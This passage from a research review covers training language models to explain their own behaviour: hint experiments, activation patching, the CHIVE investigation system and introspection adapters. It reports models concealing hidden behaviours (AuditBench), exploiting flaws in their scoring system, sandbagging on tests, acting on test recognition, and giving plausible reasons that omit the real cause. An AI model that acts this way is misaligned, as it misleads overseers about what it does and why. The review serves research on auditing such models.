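To check whether the trained model had simply become easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the trained model itself. This is a demanding comparison, because the copy started from the same parameters and learned from up-to-date labels. The copy's behaviour also changed during training, and it too explained its own new behaviour better than the behaviour in its labels.

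### Do the answer and the explanation share a mechanism?

The researchers then looked inside the network for a common cause of the answer and the explanation. They took two questions with the same hint, one where removing the hint changes the answer and one where it doesn't. They copied activations from one question to the other, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. If the answer and the explanation rely on the same activations, copies that strongly affect one should strongly affect the other.

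The correlation was 0.89 in the regularised model, 0.53 in the model trained without the regulariser and 0.20 in the original model. This result, like the attribution similarity in the shopping experiments, suggests that a faithful model uses some of the same parts to act and to report on its behaviour.

The result is less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint, which the explanation has to predict. Copying activations from a "change" question to an "unchanged" one moved that answer and the explanation together, but copying in the other direction did not. The effects were also about half as large. The researchers cannot explain the asymmetry, though they note that this version of the test is noisier because the two prompts share fewer tokens.

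### When coupling appears

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling appears when the labels stay mostly true of the model throughout training. The regulariser would help by keeping the model close to its labels. Even a weight of λ = 0.005 was enough.

They tested this more directly by writing new labels at every training step and making a chosen share of them false. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were true of the current model. At 60% or below, the explanations became poor by either standard. The model's behaviour had changed by the same amount in all these runs, so closeness to the labels mattered more than closeness to the original behaviour.

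After Qwen was trained entirely on explanations of Llama's behaviour, its explanations still described Qwen better than Llama, although the two models' true explanations agreed on only 53% of examples. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations did fall, from 88% to 69%. The 70% threshold may not be general, because the false labels in the relabelling experiment were random, while those in this experiment were true of a similar model.

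Varying the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, gave the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. The gap between Self and Orig widened at high learning rates, even though the model drifted far from the behaviour its labels described and coupling should have disappeared. There was no gap at the lowest rate, where the model had drifted least. The researchers report this as counter-evidence and suggest that several factors compete. Explanations also became less accurate overall at high rates, with the Orig score falling faster than the Self score, so a wide gap doesn't mean that the explanations are good.

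When the researchers trained an adapter instead of the whole network, coupling appeared only if the adapter's rank, a measure of its size, was 96 or more. Smaller adapters also changed the model's behaviour, so a lack of drift can't explain why they didn't produce coupling.

Coupling also extended to behaviour that the explanation training never covered. The researchers trained the model to give particular answers to invented questions, such as ones about the "Lomar schema for cataloging pseudoalloy microphases", but trained it to explain its answers only to ordinary questions. It then correctly explained the effect of hints for 90.5% of the invented questions. A model that had not been trained on the invented questions could explain the first model's answers only at chance level.

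Explanation training had some side effects. The researchers combined it with other training and tested two models. In one of them, scores fell by about five percentage points on mathematics problems and by nearly seven on a test of truthfulness. Most other scores changed by less than two points or improved.

### Training on real oddities

A planted hint is an unusually simple cause. *Would this change your answer?* notes that one training method raised performance by 35 percentage points with hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. The paper's system, CHIVE, released in August 2026, finds causes that nobody planted, such as the input names that misled Gemma about randomNum.

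For each odd behaviour, CHIVE's Claude model writes a yes-or-no question asking whether a single response shows it. An agent can then measure how often the behaviour occurs before and after each prompt edit, using up to 30 responses each time. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's conclusion.

In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30 responses. Like the shoppers with the stockings, Qwen had given a sensible reason and left out the position.

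The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were plausible because they came from ideas the agent had chosen to test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 claims about itself, and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000. The larger model had investigated itself, so its training didn't depend on a stronger model's investigations.

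This training included no planted hints for either model. The researchers then asked whether removing a hint, or a user's stated opinion about a Reddit story, would change the model's answer. It would in half the cases. The accuracies below follow from the rates of true and false alarms they report. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts for comparison.

| Model and task | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
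|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice hint | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple-choice hint | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Training on varied, natural cases therefore helped the models on a kind of case they had not seen, though the gains were uneven. Both models also improved substantially on new CHIVE claims, including some from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and performed about as well as Opus.

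### Asking "why?" works less well

A yes-or-no question already includes the possible cause, but people usually want the model to find the cause itself. The researchers therefore also trained models on CHIVE's full reports, which list causes, supporting experiments and rejected ideas. They then asked "Why did you answer X?" and checked whether the model cited the hint or the user's opinion when, and only when, it had affected the answer.

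Accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68 for Qwen3.5-397B, slightly above Opus's 0.64. Qwen3-8B didn't improve. After training, its explanations gave the user's opinion as the reason in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't, so it had learned to give that kind of explanation but not when it was true.

The researchers also gave the explanations to five observer models, which had to predict the effect of edits to the prompt. Explanations from untrained models made no difference. Those from trained models were confident, specific and often wrong, so they helped the weakest observers but hurt the strongest.

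The same explanations can make one observer more accurate and another less accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the explanations imply the right prediction 65% of the time and that every observer always follows them. An observer that would have been right 55% of the time without them gains 10 percentage points, while one that would have been right 80% of the time loses 15. Someone who tested only the first observer would conclude that the training had worked.

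*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations helped observers even without special training, but most of its cases were short lists of facts about a patient or an employee. CHIVE's transcripts are longer, and the behaviours in them had surprised a strong model.

### Two results on privileged access

CHIVE ran the standard comparison between a model and an outsider. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, and did the same with claims about Llama. In both cases, the outsider predicted the effects of edits as well as the model itself did. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-explanation with nearly the same pair of models.

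| | Removed hints (Li and colleagues) | CHIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Possible causes | One planted hint | Many, found by experiment |
| What the explainer predicts | The new answer, a single letter | Whether a behaviour becomes much more or less common |
| Does it see the model's original response? | No | Yes |
| Training examples | About 12,600 | About 24,000 |
| Advantage of self-explanation | 25 points for Qwen, 7 for Llama | None found |

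CHIVE does not establish why the results differ, but it suggests two possible explanations. Privileged access may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none when models predicted the effect of hints. Alternatively, a model may first have to learn what generally matters in such varied cases, and 24,000 examples may be too few for any private information to show.

The differences in design suggest a simpler explanation. A network can work out a one-letter answer in a single pass through its layers, so Qwen can predict its own answer by starting to produce it. It can't compose 30 long responses to an edited prompt in one pass, so both it and the outsider have to infer from the transcript which edits usually matter, and the outsider can use the transcript equally well. *Looking Inward* reported the same pattern, with an advantage on short answers and mostly failure on long ones. Guo and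 colleagues did too, with their weakest result on refusals, their only task where the behaviour was a free-form response.

Training methods may also have contributed. CHIVE trained adapters of rank 64, and Guo and colleagues found no coupling below rank 96 on the hint task. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the CHIVE comparison with the whole network trainable, first on behaviours that a single word decides and then on behaviours that take a paragraph. If the advantage appears only for single-word behaviours, the length of the behaviour is the more likely cause.

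### What is an explanation worth if an outsider could give it?

It makes no difference to the teacher whether an outsider could have given the same true explanation. Asking the assistant itself is convenient because, as Li points out, people can ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, without a second model or special tools.

Collecting the training data for Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000, and the trained model predicted its own behaviour about as well as Opus, which had no special training, predicted it. A company with access to a stronger model could have that model read the transcripts instead of paying for training data. The developer of the strongest model doesn't have this option, so the experiment in which Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself is more relevant to that developer.

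A model that can still explain itself accurately after an update is useful, because a separate model trained on its old behaviour may be wrong about the new behaviour. In the experiment with invented questions, the model needed no new explanation labels to explain answers it had just learned. This saves money, even if a separate model trained on fresh data could explain them equally well.

Privileged access matters most where nobody can check the model's answer. Developers can test whether a hint affected a model's behaviour by deleting the hint and rerunning the model, but they may have no clean edit for testing whether it behaved well because it silently recognised a test. A model that has only learned which edits usually matter would still give a plausible answer, and its good record on checkable cases would be little reason to believe it. A model that reports on its own processing would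 deserve more trust, but developers can't tell from accuracy on checkable cases which kind of model they have.

Outsiders can't yet fill this gap by reading activations. CHIVE gave Opus three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled features. Opus's AUROC on claims about Gemma-3-27B was 0.814 without the tools and 0.808 to 0.812 with them. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never indicated that one led to the other.

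### Introspection adapters

All these methods concern a particular response. A developer may instead want to know whether a model has picked up a habit that nobody has noticed. In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues trained a single adapter that makes many models describe such habits.

Researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or making errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one further adapter, shared by all the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour in answer to general questions. Because each copy needed a different report, the adapter couldn't succeed by memorising one description. In a second stage, the researchers used preference tuning to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

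The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models whose makers had trained them not to disclose their hidden behaviours. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. One of the guesses was right 59% of the time when the agent could use the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

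A model can report some of its habits without reporting the aim behind them. One model had learned habits that exploited flaws in the system scoring its answers. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 such habits, up from 2, but never said that it was trying to please the scoring system. The adapter also did worse with habits that the original model had before the researchers copied it. In two tests, models reported a habit 22% and 26% of the time when it was added after the adapter's training, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the habit had been present throughout.

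Very small adapters worked surprisingly well. In Qwen3-14B, a single-layer adapter of the lowest possible rank achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already in the network and that a small change was enough to bring it out. They don't claim that the adapter gives models introspection in the sense of *Looking Inward*. Showing that would require a comparison with outsiders.

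False reports are the biggest practical problem. The adapter tends to make a model report one of the trained behaviours even when it has none of them. The researchers tried the adapter on two models that deliberately underperform on tests, a behaviour called sandbagging. These models reported something like sandbagging in 33% of their answers, but models with other hidden behaviours did so in 15.8%. If one in ten of the models a company checks is sandbagging, a single report at these rates raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%. The company would then have to test the model's abilities in other ways to find out whether the report is true.
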